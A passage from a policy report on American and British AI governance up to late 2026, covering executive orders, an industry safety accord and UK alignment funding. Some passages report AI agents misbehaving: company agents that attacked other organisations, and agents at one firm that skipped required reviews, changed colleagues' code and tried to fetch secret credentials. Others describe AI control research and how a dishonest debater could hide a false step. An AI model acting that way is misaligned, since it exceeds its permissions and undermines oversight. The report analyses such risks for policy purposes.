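It also relied on AGI being far away. The council had good reason to distrust optimistic predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council also noted a case where progress had surprised experts. On a popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. Expert estimates in the council's own footnote put AGI anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, and the earliest of these left the government 14 years to prepare.

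### How the research aim survived

Trump's first administration updated the research plan in 2019. It added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies, and left the passage on long-term safety and value alignment largely unchanged.

In 2022 the White House asked for comments on a further revision. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) supported all eight strategies but found a gap in the one on people and AI working together. The institute agreed with the 2016 plan that value alignment was an open area of research, but asked to whom AI systems were supposed to be aligned. It argued that a system designed to support one individual needs a fundamentally different design from one that supports society as a whole. One of its examples was software that does what an employer wants by using last-minute data to set the hours of low-paid workers, which leaves them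 with unpredictable schedules.

The institute did not mention AGI. It asked for safety research to prepare for more advanced systems, because some methods would still work on them while others would have to change. It also said researchers had not settled how much weight to give near-term and long-term problems, and recommended a range of views rather than a single official answer.

The Biden administration's May 2023 update was more explicit about long-term risks, naming among them the existential risk from AGI, whether developed through self-modifying systems or by other means. It also gave more space to equity and civil rights. Over seven years, three administrations had kept alignment on the federal research agenda, but none of their plans imposed requirements on companies.

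### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly five times what the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.

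The order's definition of the models it was concerned with listed three dangerous abilities: helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore part of a binding American rule. But the rule only required companies to report, so a company with alarming test results could still release its model.

The same order had long sections on civil rights and privacy. For example, it required the Department of Health and Human Services to plan how states and cities should use automated systems in public benefits. The plan had to cover checks for unjust denials and a way for applicants to appeal to a human, which the families in the housing benefit example would have needed. Other agencies had to write guidance on discrimination in hiring and tenant screening, and on techniques that protect personal data.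 Most of this work fell to federal agencies rather than companies.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. In a later order, the White House described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

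The reporting duty and the civil rights programme therefore lost their legal basis on the same day. Putting AGI risk and near-term harms into one order had given each the support of the other's advocates, but a new president could still revoke both. Some protection against unfair decisions survived elsewhere. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess their effects and offer people a way to appeal. These rules cover only the federal government's own use of AI, so they would not apply to a state-run benefits system.

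### The AI Action Plan and the order against "woke AI"

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept part of the old research aim. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why an advanced model produces a particular output. It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to understand how models work internally, control them and make them harder to manipulate. It also called for the next edition of the research plan to prioritise this work. The stated reason was mainly that the armed forces cannot safely rely on unpredictable systems. A researcher worried about AGI might want much the same programme for different reasons.

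The plan reversed the previous policy on bias. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks, along with references to misinformation and climate change. Work on discrimination lost official support because the administration objected to the policy on discrimination itself. Critics of AGI policy often fear a different cause, that attention to future machines will crowd out such work.

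On the same day Trump signed an order entitled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and may have to pay to remove the system.

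This rule concerns value alignment because it requires suppliers to give models certain values. Gabriel left open who has the right to choose those values, and the rule gives that choice to the president and his officials. It binds only companies that sell to the government, but a company that trains one model for all its customers may find it cheaper to apply the government's terms to all of them.

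Neutrality is also harder to define than the order implies. Suppose an agency asks a language model whether a recruitment test is fair. The model could compare the pass rates of ethnic groups, or it could check only that all candidates sat the same test under the same conditions. Each approach depends on a view about what fairness requires, so a developer would be making a value judgement whether it trained the model to include the group comparison or to leave it out.

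### Overriding state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written many of the binding rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and made some federal broadband money depend on a state's conduct. The order also called for a bill to replace state rules with a national standard, with exceptions that included child safety.

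The order singles out a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems making important decisions did not discriminate. The White House objects that such a law may force a system to give false answers to avoid different results for different groups. That could happen if, for example, a company altered accurate medical predictions to make two groups look alike. In the benefits office, correcting for the skewed inspections would make the system's estimates more accurate, so the objection does not apply there.

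The order could also threaten state laws on frontier models. It directs officials to identify state laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the constitutional right to free speech, and it asks the federal communications regulator to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones. California's Senate Bill 53 is largely a disclosure law. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

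An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only a court or Congress can. But if the policy succeeded without a strong federal replacement, people worried about biased decisions and people worried about AGI would both lose protection. The two groups therefore share an interest in this dispute, although they compete for research money.

### Defence planning and early access to models

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, mentions AGI by name. It required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study where advanced AI is heading, including systems that might approach or reach AGI. The committee must also assess rivals' progress, propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. This fits the case for acting early, since the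 committee is considering AGI before it exists. But it focuses on military use and has no authority over the companies that might build AGI.

The president signed a further order on 2 June 2026, having postponed the signing less than two weeks before (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it asks for one month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Washington Times (2026) reports that access is voluntary and that the order forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement. The opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal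 to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

A month's access gives officials some warning, which is one of the things advocates of early action call for. But the order covers only models that pass a threshold of advanced hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its supervisors might never qualify. Even for models that do, the order leaves the decision about release to the company.

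### Company heads ask for a slower pace

The incidents of summer 2026 led some company heads to ask for more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

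Part of the proposal needs governments, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. The leading firms' motives are open to suspicion, since a slower race would help them keep their lead. But they had also just discovered that their own agents had attacked other organisations, so the request was more than marketing.

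Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has argued that tighter restrictions could hold back AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, which also attributes his new name for the technology to a wish to calm industry leaders' concerns.

### The White House Accord

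On 29 September the president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, reproduces its main commitments. Each company promises four things:

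- controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

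The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

The president and the leading developers have signed a commitment on alignment, which would have been hard to imagine in 2016. The commitment is that a model behave "as intended" by its developer, so it is a promise of intent alignment. None of the four commitments deals with discrimination or privacy, and a biased system that worked exactly as its developer intended could pass every check.

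Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint the auditor and that the Accord prescribes no single method of testing. The companies will meet to work out common standards. Firms also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law specifies what financial accounts must show and punishes false statements. Under the Accord, a company whose auditor finds a serious fault must tell its own board, but the four commitments do not require it to tell the government or to stop training.

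*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented this as a deliberate choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. The Accord could still be useful if the auditors get real access and publish what they find. It partly meets Amodei's request for outside evaluators, but not his request for coordination on the pace of progress.

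### A new official name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". It applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change statutes or earlier regulations. Trump had told the United Nations a week before that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, describes the order as an attempt to improve the reputation of an unpopular technology. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose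 a new data centre in their community.

The order's first section praises systems that far exceed what the founders of the field imagined, but its definition of "Super Intelligence" is much broader. For now, the term means what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. This includes spam filters and the program that ranked the housing benefit claims.

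Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that the president had taken over an existing technical term. This matters for AGI policy because the term now also covers spam filters, so an official who wants to warn colleagues about machines that surpass the best human minds has to find another word. The underlying legal definition is also incomplete, because it describes systems whose objectives people define, whereas much of the concern about alignment is that a system may end up pursuing objectives that nobody defined.

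The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him draft legislation with a new definition that reflects the capabilities it describes. There was no public sign of a draft by then, but the adviser had no duty to publish it, so it may exist. The same day, Trump announced instead that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new name mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with an analysis of costs and benefits, and could face a free speech challenge.

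A new definition could matter a good deal if Congress adopted a narrow one, limited to systems at or above human level, because lawmakers could then create special duties for that category. A broad definition that simply replaced the old term throughout federal law would leave existing duties unchanged.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The Force is due to report around the start of February 2027, within days of the Pentagon's committee. None of the three named members runs a department whose main work is enforcing civil rights or privacy law, which suggests that security and economic competition will come first.

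Outside groups are already trying to influence its work. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure could give a government earlier warning if AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors, since progress could then speed up inside a company long before anyone outside sees a new product.

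### RAND's argument for keeping options open

RAND, a nonprofit research institution that has long advised the American government on defence, proposed a different approach, "Freedom of Action", in the same month as the Accord. Its paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026), published on 15 September, describes seven possible strategies for superintelligence, each of which depends on unsettled assumptions and could fail in its own way. The paper argues that a government that commits to one strategy too early or too late loses the chance to use the others, so it should spend money now on capacities that would serve several of them.

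*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises the seven strategies. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the matter. Three of the strategies are based on the assumption that people can live with advanced AI. The United States could seek dominance and suppress its rivals' programmes, develop safe superintelligence jointly with other countries including China, or prepare through voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Three others are meant to prevent the technology or help people survive it: a verifiable worldwide moratorium above set thresholds, a halt at home backed by force against foreign programmes, and, as a last resort, hardened settlements in which some people could live on. The seventh is acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid trial and error to produce safety along the way.

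The choice among them depends on five uncertainties:

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time, build defences and resilience | The case for faster development grows |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it becomes more attractive | Restraint or suppression becomes more attractive |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative strategies become available | Only coercion could enforce restraint |
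| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense for the United States | Nobody can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can technology controls stop a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead even if some hold back |

Some investments are useful in several of these cases. The government would need to track where large numbers of AI chips are and what they are used for, whether to verify a moratorium, police a joint project with China, or know whom to deter. The strategy includes such monitoring, along with safety research, emergency plans, regulatory expertise and better information for decision-makers. It resembles the approach of *Radical Optionality*, but RAND wants to preserve American advantage as well as human control.

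This is a good argument for building capacity, but it is less helpful for deciding when to use that capacity, because some options last longer than others. A moratorium becomes harder to arrange every year that more countries acquire chips and learn to train powerful models, while emergency plans stay useful for much longer. A government that wanted to keep a moratorium possible might have to restrict the spread of chips or models now, which would already be a commitment. The aim of American advantage might also make it harder to persuade China to join a shared project. Better regulators and more informed citizens could help with near-term harms, but discrimination and privacy are not among the strategy's main components as Clark describes it.

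RAND lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Longview among the philanthropic donors to the work. All three support efforts to reduce AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

Writing eight days before the Accord, Clark thought American policy was mostly the acceleration strategy, which he compared to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes. The Accord, which is voluntary and includes outside evaluation, looks somewhat more like the preparedness strategy. But preparedness also requires incident reporting and a government able to cope with an accident, and the Accord's four commitments provide neither.

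### The November election and the bills now expected

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That figure combines several concerns, and a voter who opposed a data centre because of electricity prices did not necessarily want Congress to prepare for AGI or address biased decisions.

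Republicans are trying to pass an AI law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte hopes to complete a bill from the summer that he co-wrote. The bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and $100m a year from 2027 to 2029. The center is the Commerce Department body that the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. A later president could not remove the statute by executive order, so the center would be more secure than it has been so far.

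Democrats want stronger duties for AI companies. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Her version would expand safety-incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. California could then keep stricter rules, which the December 2025 order was meant to prevent. The bill would also make companies disclose their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, and submit that use to audits. The 2016 plan had called for research on self-monitoring and confinement to address this kind of recursive self-improvement.

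More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI system failures quickly and advise Congress on its response. Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and government authority to halt the release of models that carry a catastrophic risk. No federal measure since 2016 has given officials the power to halt a release. Democrats also plan to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, so privacy may receive attention too.

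State legislatures could act sooner than any of them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took six governorships, for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. Many candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. If those states pass new laws, the dispute over federal override will affect more people than it did in 2025.

The majorities in Congress are large but too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Any statute will therefore need Republican support. Committees can issue subpoenas with a simple majority, so Congress will probably investigate the companies' safety incidents before it imposes new duties to prevent them.

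## United Kingdom: from a sentence in the 2021 strategy to public funding of alignment research

British governments have also avoided placing duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, but they have funded alignment research. In 2021 ministers devoted a few paragraphs of a long strategy to AGI. By 2026 Britain had a government institute that tests frontier models and a fund that had awarded over £27m to alignment researchers, but it still had no law requiring developers to let the institute see a model before release.

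### What the 2021 strategy promised

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan concerned mostly with skills, data, investment and the use of AI in business. In a short section on risk and long-term development near the end, the government promises to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Earlier in the strategy, ministers say that their "first focus" is on existing systems, and note that since the 1950s AI researchers have been promising breakthroughs in about 20 years' time. But they also consider it critical to watch how the technology develops and to steer it in a "human-aligned direction". Five years earlier, the Obama administration's advisers had concluded that long-term concerns about AGI should have little effect on policy.

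The section on risk gave departments several tasks:

- The Office for AI, then the central policy team, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and would check how much technical expertise the government had.
- The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly.
- The Ministry of Defence would explain how it develops and uses AI.
- Officials would review emerging technologies in a National Resilience Strategy, and would work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.
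- They would also ask defence staff and leading researchers how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.
- A national research programme would support safety through its emphasis on AI theory.

Most of these tasks are to assess, monitor or consider something. None came with its own budget, and the government did not promise to fund alignment research. The only legal power ministers cited was the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them block certain takeovers but would not apply to a company that built a dangerous system itself.

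Regulators already enforced laws on bias and data protection. The Equality Act covers discrimination by algorithm, and the Information Commissioner's Office polices the use of personal data. The strategy added a standard for telling the public how government bodies use algorithms and a plan to develop independent checks on AI systems.

The government was also consulting on whether to explicitly authorise organisations to use sensitive personal data to detect bias. In the housing benefit example, the ministry would have to obtain data on ethnicity before anyone could compare how long minority and majority applicants waited. Reducing one near-term harm, bias, can therefore increase the other, loss of privacy, because checking for discrimination means holding more private information.

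So in 2021 the UK had statutes and regulators for near-term harms, and some officials were paying attention to AGI. But the same consultation questioned one of the protections against near-term harms, the limits on decisions that a computer makes alone, and Parliament loosened those limits in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. People can still contest such a decision and ask for a human to review it.

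The government published its white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, after promising it for early 2022. The paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, without any new law.

### The taskforce and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made ministers act faster. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on large AI models with an initial £100m, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. The taskforce was originally meant both to build up British capability and to make the technology safe. By September, when the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, it was concentrating on safety.

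On 1 and 2 November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The latter is a concern about what this report calls intent alignment. The signatories also wrote that governments needed to address fairness, bias and privacy.

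The Declaration is not binding. The summit's practical results were the scientific assessment that Bengio later led and an understanding that several leading companies would let governments test new models before release. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and other countries soon set up their own.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They complained that the summit concentrated on remote, speculative risks while people were already losing jobs or being refused loans because of an algorithm. They also objected that large technology companies had a prominent place at the summit, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had almost none.

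The government had explained its choice of subject in September, in an introduction to the summit. It said that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy were better places to deal with bias, discrimination and misinformation, and that it did not mean to play these down. In Britain, it said, domestic policy meant the work announced in the white paper. When the letter came out, a spokesperson said the guests would include civil society as well as governments, companies and academics.

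Limiting a two-day meeting to one subject makes sense, and no other forum was bringing American and Chinese ministers together to discuss loss of control. But the answer depended on domestic policy being adequate, and the white paper had proposed no new law. The answer also did little to address the second complaint. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, sided with the critics in a speech in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm cancels his health insurance.

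### Why "safety" became "security"

Under the government's November 2023 plans, the new institute was to study privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In early research, it tested whether a language model gave different careers advice to people of different sexes and social classes.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That was probably true for most of the staff, but the government was removing bias testing, which had been part of the job.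 The institute's remit still included the risk of losing control of AI.

The timing suggests that ministers may have wanted to please the US government. Three days earlier, JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The government gave only the security reason, which is plausible because a small institute can't study everything.

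No single body took over what the institute gave up. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees online platforms and must take free expression into account. Departments also have guidance for their own projects. According to the law firm TLT (2026), the government's new AI Risk Management Toolkit lists nine categories of risk, including fairness and legal compliance, and refers public bodies to equality and data protection law.

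Of these bodies, the information commissioner's staff have been the most visible on new kinds of AI. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), an executive director at the commissioner's office, warned companies that an AI agent may access a user's contacts to send party invitations, and so handle the data of people who never agreed to it. Malcolm promised guidance for spring 2027 and action against firms that rush to market without privacy controls.

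Unlike the AI Security Institute, these regulators have real powers, but they mostly examine a system only once it is in use. The equality commission can investigate an employer whose recruitment software rejects too many women. It doesn't have the institute's early access to the underlying model, so a bias shared by thousands of employers' software may be discovered one complaint at a time. The change of remit did not cause all of this problem, but it excluded the body best placed to help.

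### How the Alignment Project works

On 30 July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched what it called a global fund of over £15m for alignment research (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27m. More than 800 teams had applied, and about 60 had won grants.

The grants in this first round ranged from £50,000 to £1m, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power, and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funds, and four companies that build powerful models or supply the computing for them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

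The AI Security Institute defines alignment for the project as developing systems that operate "according to our goals", without unintended or harmful behaviour and under human oversight. It doesn't specify whose goals it means. It also uses the phrase "human intent" on the same page, so the project is mainly about intent alignment. Two of the project's advisers, Bengio and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, speak of human values instead.

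The project has two research questions: how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how they can design systems that do not try. Researchers usually call work on the first question AI control, which includes monitoring a model's actions and limiting what it can access. The second question is harder, and would have to be solved for any system too capable to contain.

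The institute is particularly interested in methods that come with a mathematical guarantee. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, proposed it in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei when all three worked at OpenAI. The hope is that a judge can follow an argument about a question they could not answer alone, because refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

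That hope has a known weakness. Suppose a system argues in 1,000 steps that a piece of software is safe, and one step is false. Its opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the bad step. A judge with time to check ten steps at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it, so the dishonest side usually wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes different rules. One system breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The paper proves that an honest system can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion.

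Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, argues for proofs on the grounds that a solution must hold up under "optimization pressure", the kind of training that led the CoastRunners agent to exploit a loophole. A proof also depends less on what future models look like. But the proof covers an idealised debate, and only experiments can show whether real models trained under such rules would behave as it predicts.

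The £27m fund is small compared with what companies spend on building models. Under the invented figures used earlier, a 5 per cent chance of a £10tn disaster, the fund would pay for itself if it reduced that chance by about 0.005 per cent in relative terms, but nobody knows whether it will.

The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two other schemes: a Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 for each project on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, and an earlier programme that chose 20 projects on how AI could disrupt hospitals, financial markets and power grids. Of the institute's grants, the earlier programme comes closest to addressing harms in everyday life, though it covers large-scale disruption rather than unfair treatment.

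The Alignment Project's future is uncertain. The institute first announced on the project's website that applications would reopen in summer 2026. By August it had changed this to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A university group that hires people on a two-year grant needs some idea of whether there will be another, and the case for early action assumes that the work will continue for many years.

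### Should AI companies pay for this research?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in what the Alignment Project finds, since a discovery that makes models more obedient also makes them easier to sell, and a finding that some kind of model cannot be made safe would be bad for business. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a contribution of about £5.6m, roughly a fifth of the total. The company said the money would not influence how projects were chosen.

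Several things reduce the danger. The companies pay into a common fund with governments and charities, and the grants go to outside researchers, who can publish results that a sponsor dislikes. Much of the work is mathematics, which others can check. There is also a good case for making the companies pay for part of the solution, because they caused the problem.

The project still has close links to AI companies. Zico Kolter, one of its expert advisers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. He is also a leading researcher on how to attack and defend AI models, so a fund that excluded everyone with a company connection would lose much of the expertise it needs. Publishing which advisers assessed which applications would make any conflicts of interest easier to spot.

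Corporate backing seems less likely to lead to direct interference with a grant than to slowly affect which questions people study. The project funds research on making powerful AI behave as intended. It does not cover whether companies should be building such systems at this speed, or who should decide, and its corporate backers have little reason to want those questions added.

The institute is also supposed to judge the products of the companies that back its fund, and it relies on their goodwill to see those products. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new frontier models for a time in 2026. The institute had resumed testing by 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No British law would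 have given it access in the meantime. Relying on the companies for access threatens the institute's independence more than £5.6m in research grants does.

### The bill that has not come

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in weaker words. Two years later there was still no bill, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 did not list one.

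A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Human rights law protects both privacy and equal treatment, so such a bill would address near-term harms as well as the most powerful models. Advocates of a bill limited to frontier models might find that unhelpful, since a broad bill takes longer to write and draws more opposition, but it might also win support from groups that signed the Bletchley letter.

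Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan responded to the calls for legislation by telling an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

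John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but that is not a ban. The law's reach also depends on where training happens. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A company could therefore train a dangerous model abroad and offer it to British customers, and copyright law would not require that anybody be able to switch it off.

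### The cyber security bill

The government chose to add AI provisions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament and tightens the rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan said ministers would amend the bill to deal with loss-of-control risks, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

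Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the announcement because it contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might fall only on the power companies and hospitals that suffer an attack, not on the company whose model carried it out.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled the text of its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them. Ministers will settle much of the detail in secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

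Two commentators read the new clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Smith fears that American firms would respond by withholding products, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union.

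Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the clause does too little. He runs a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, though his point is good. The clause would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but a business that never monitored its agents could not lose oversight of them. Miller's firm found its agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One tried to fetch secret credentials from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. As he reads the bill, nobody would have to report that. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

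Smith and Miller could both be right, because a power that covers many parties can still apply only at certain times. For AGI risk, the timing is the bigger limitation, because on Miller's account the power to gather information begins only when an incident occurs, which may be too late. The clause would still be useful for learning from smaller failures.

### Ten gaps and a proposed compact

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the first report of a long inquiry. The MPs praise the AI Security Institute but point out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents. They identify ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

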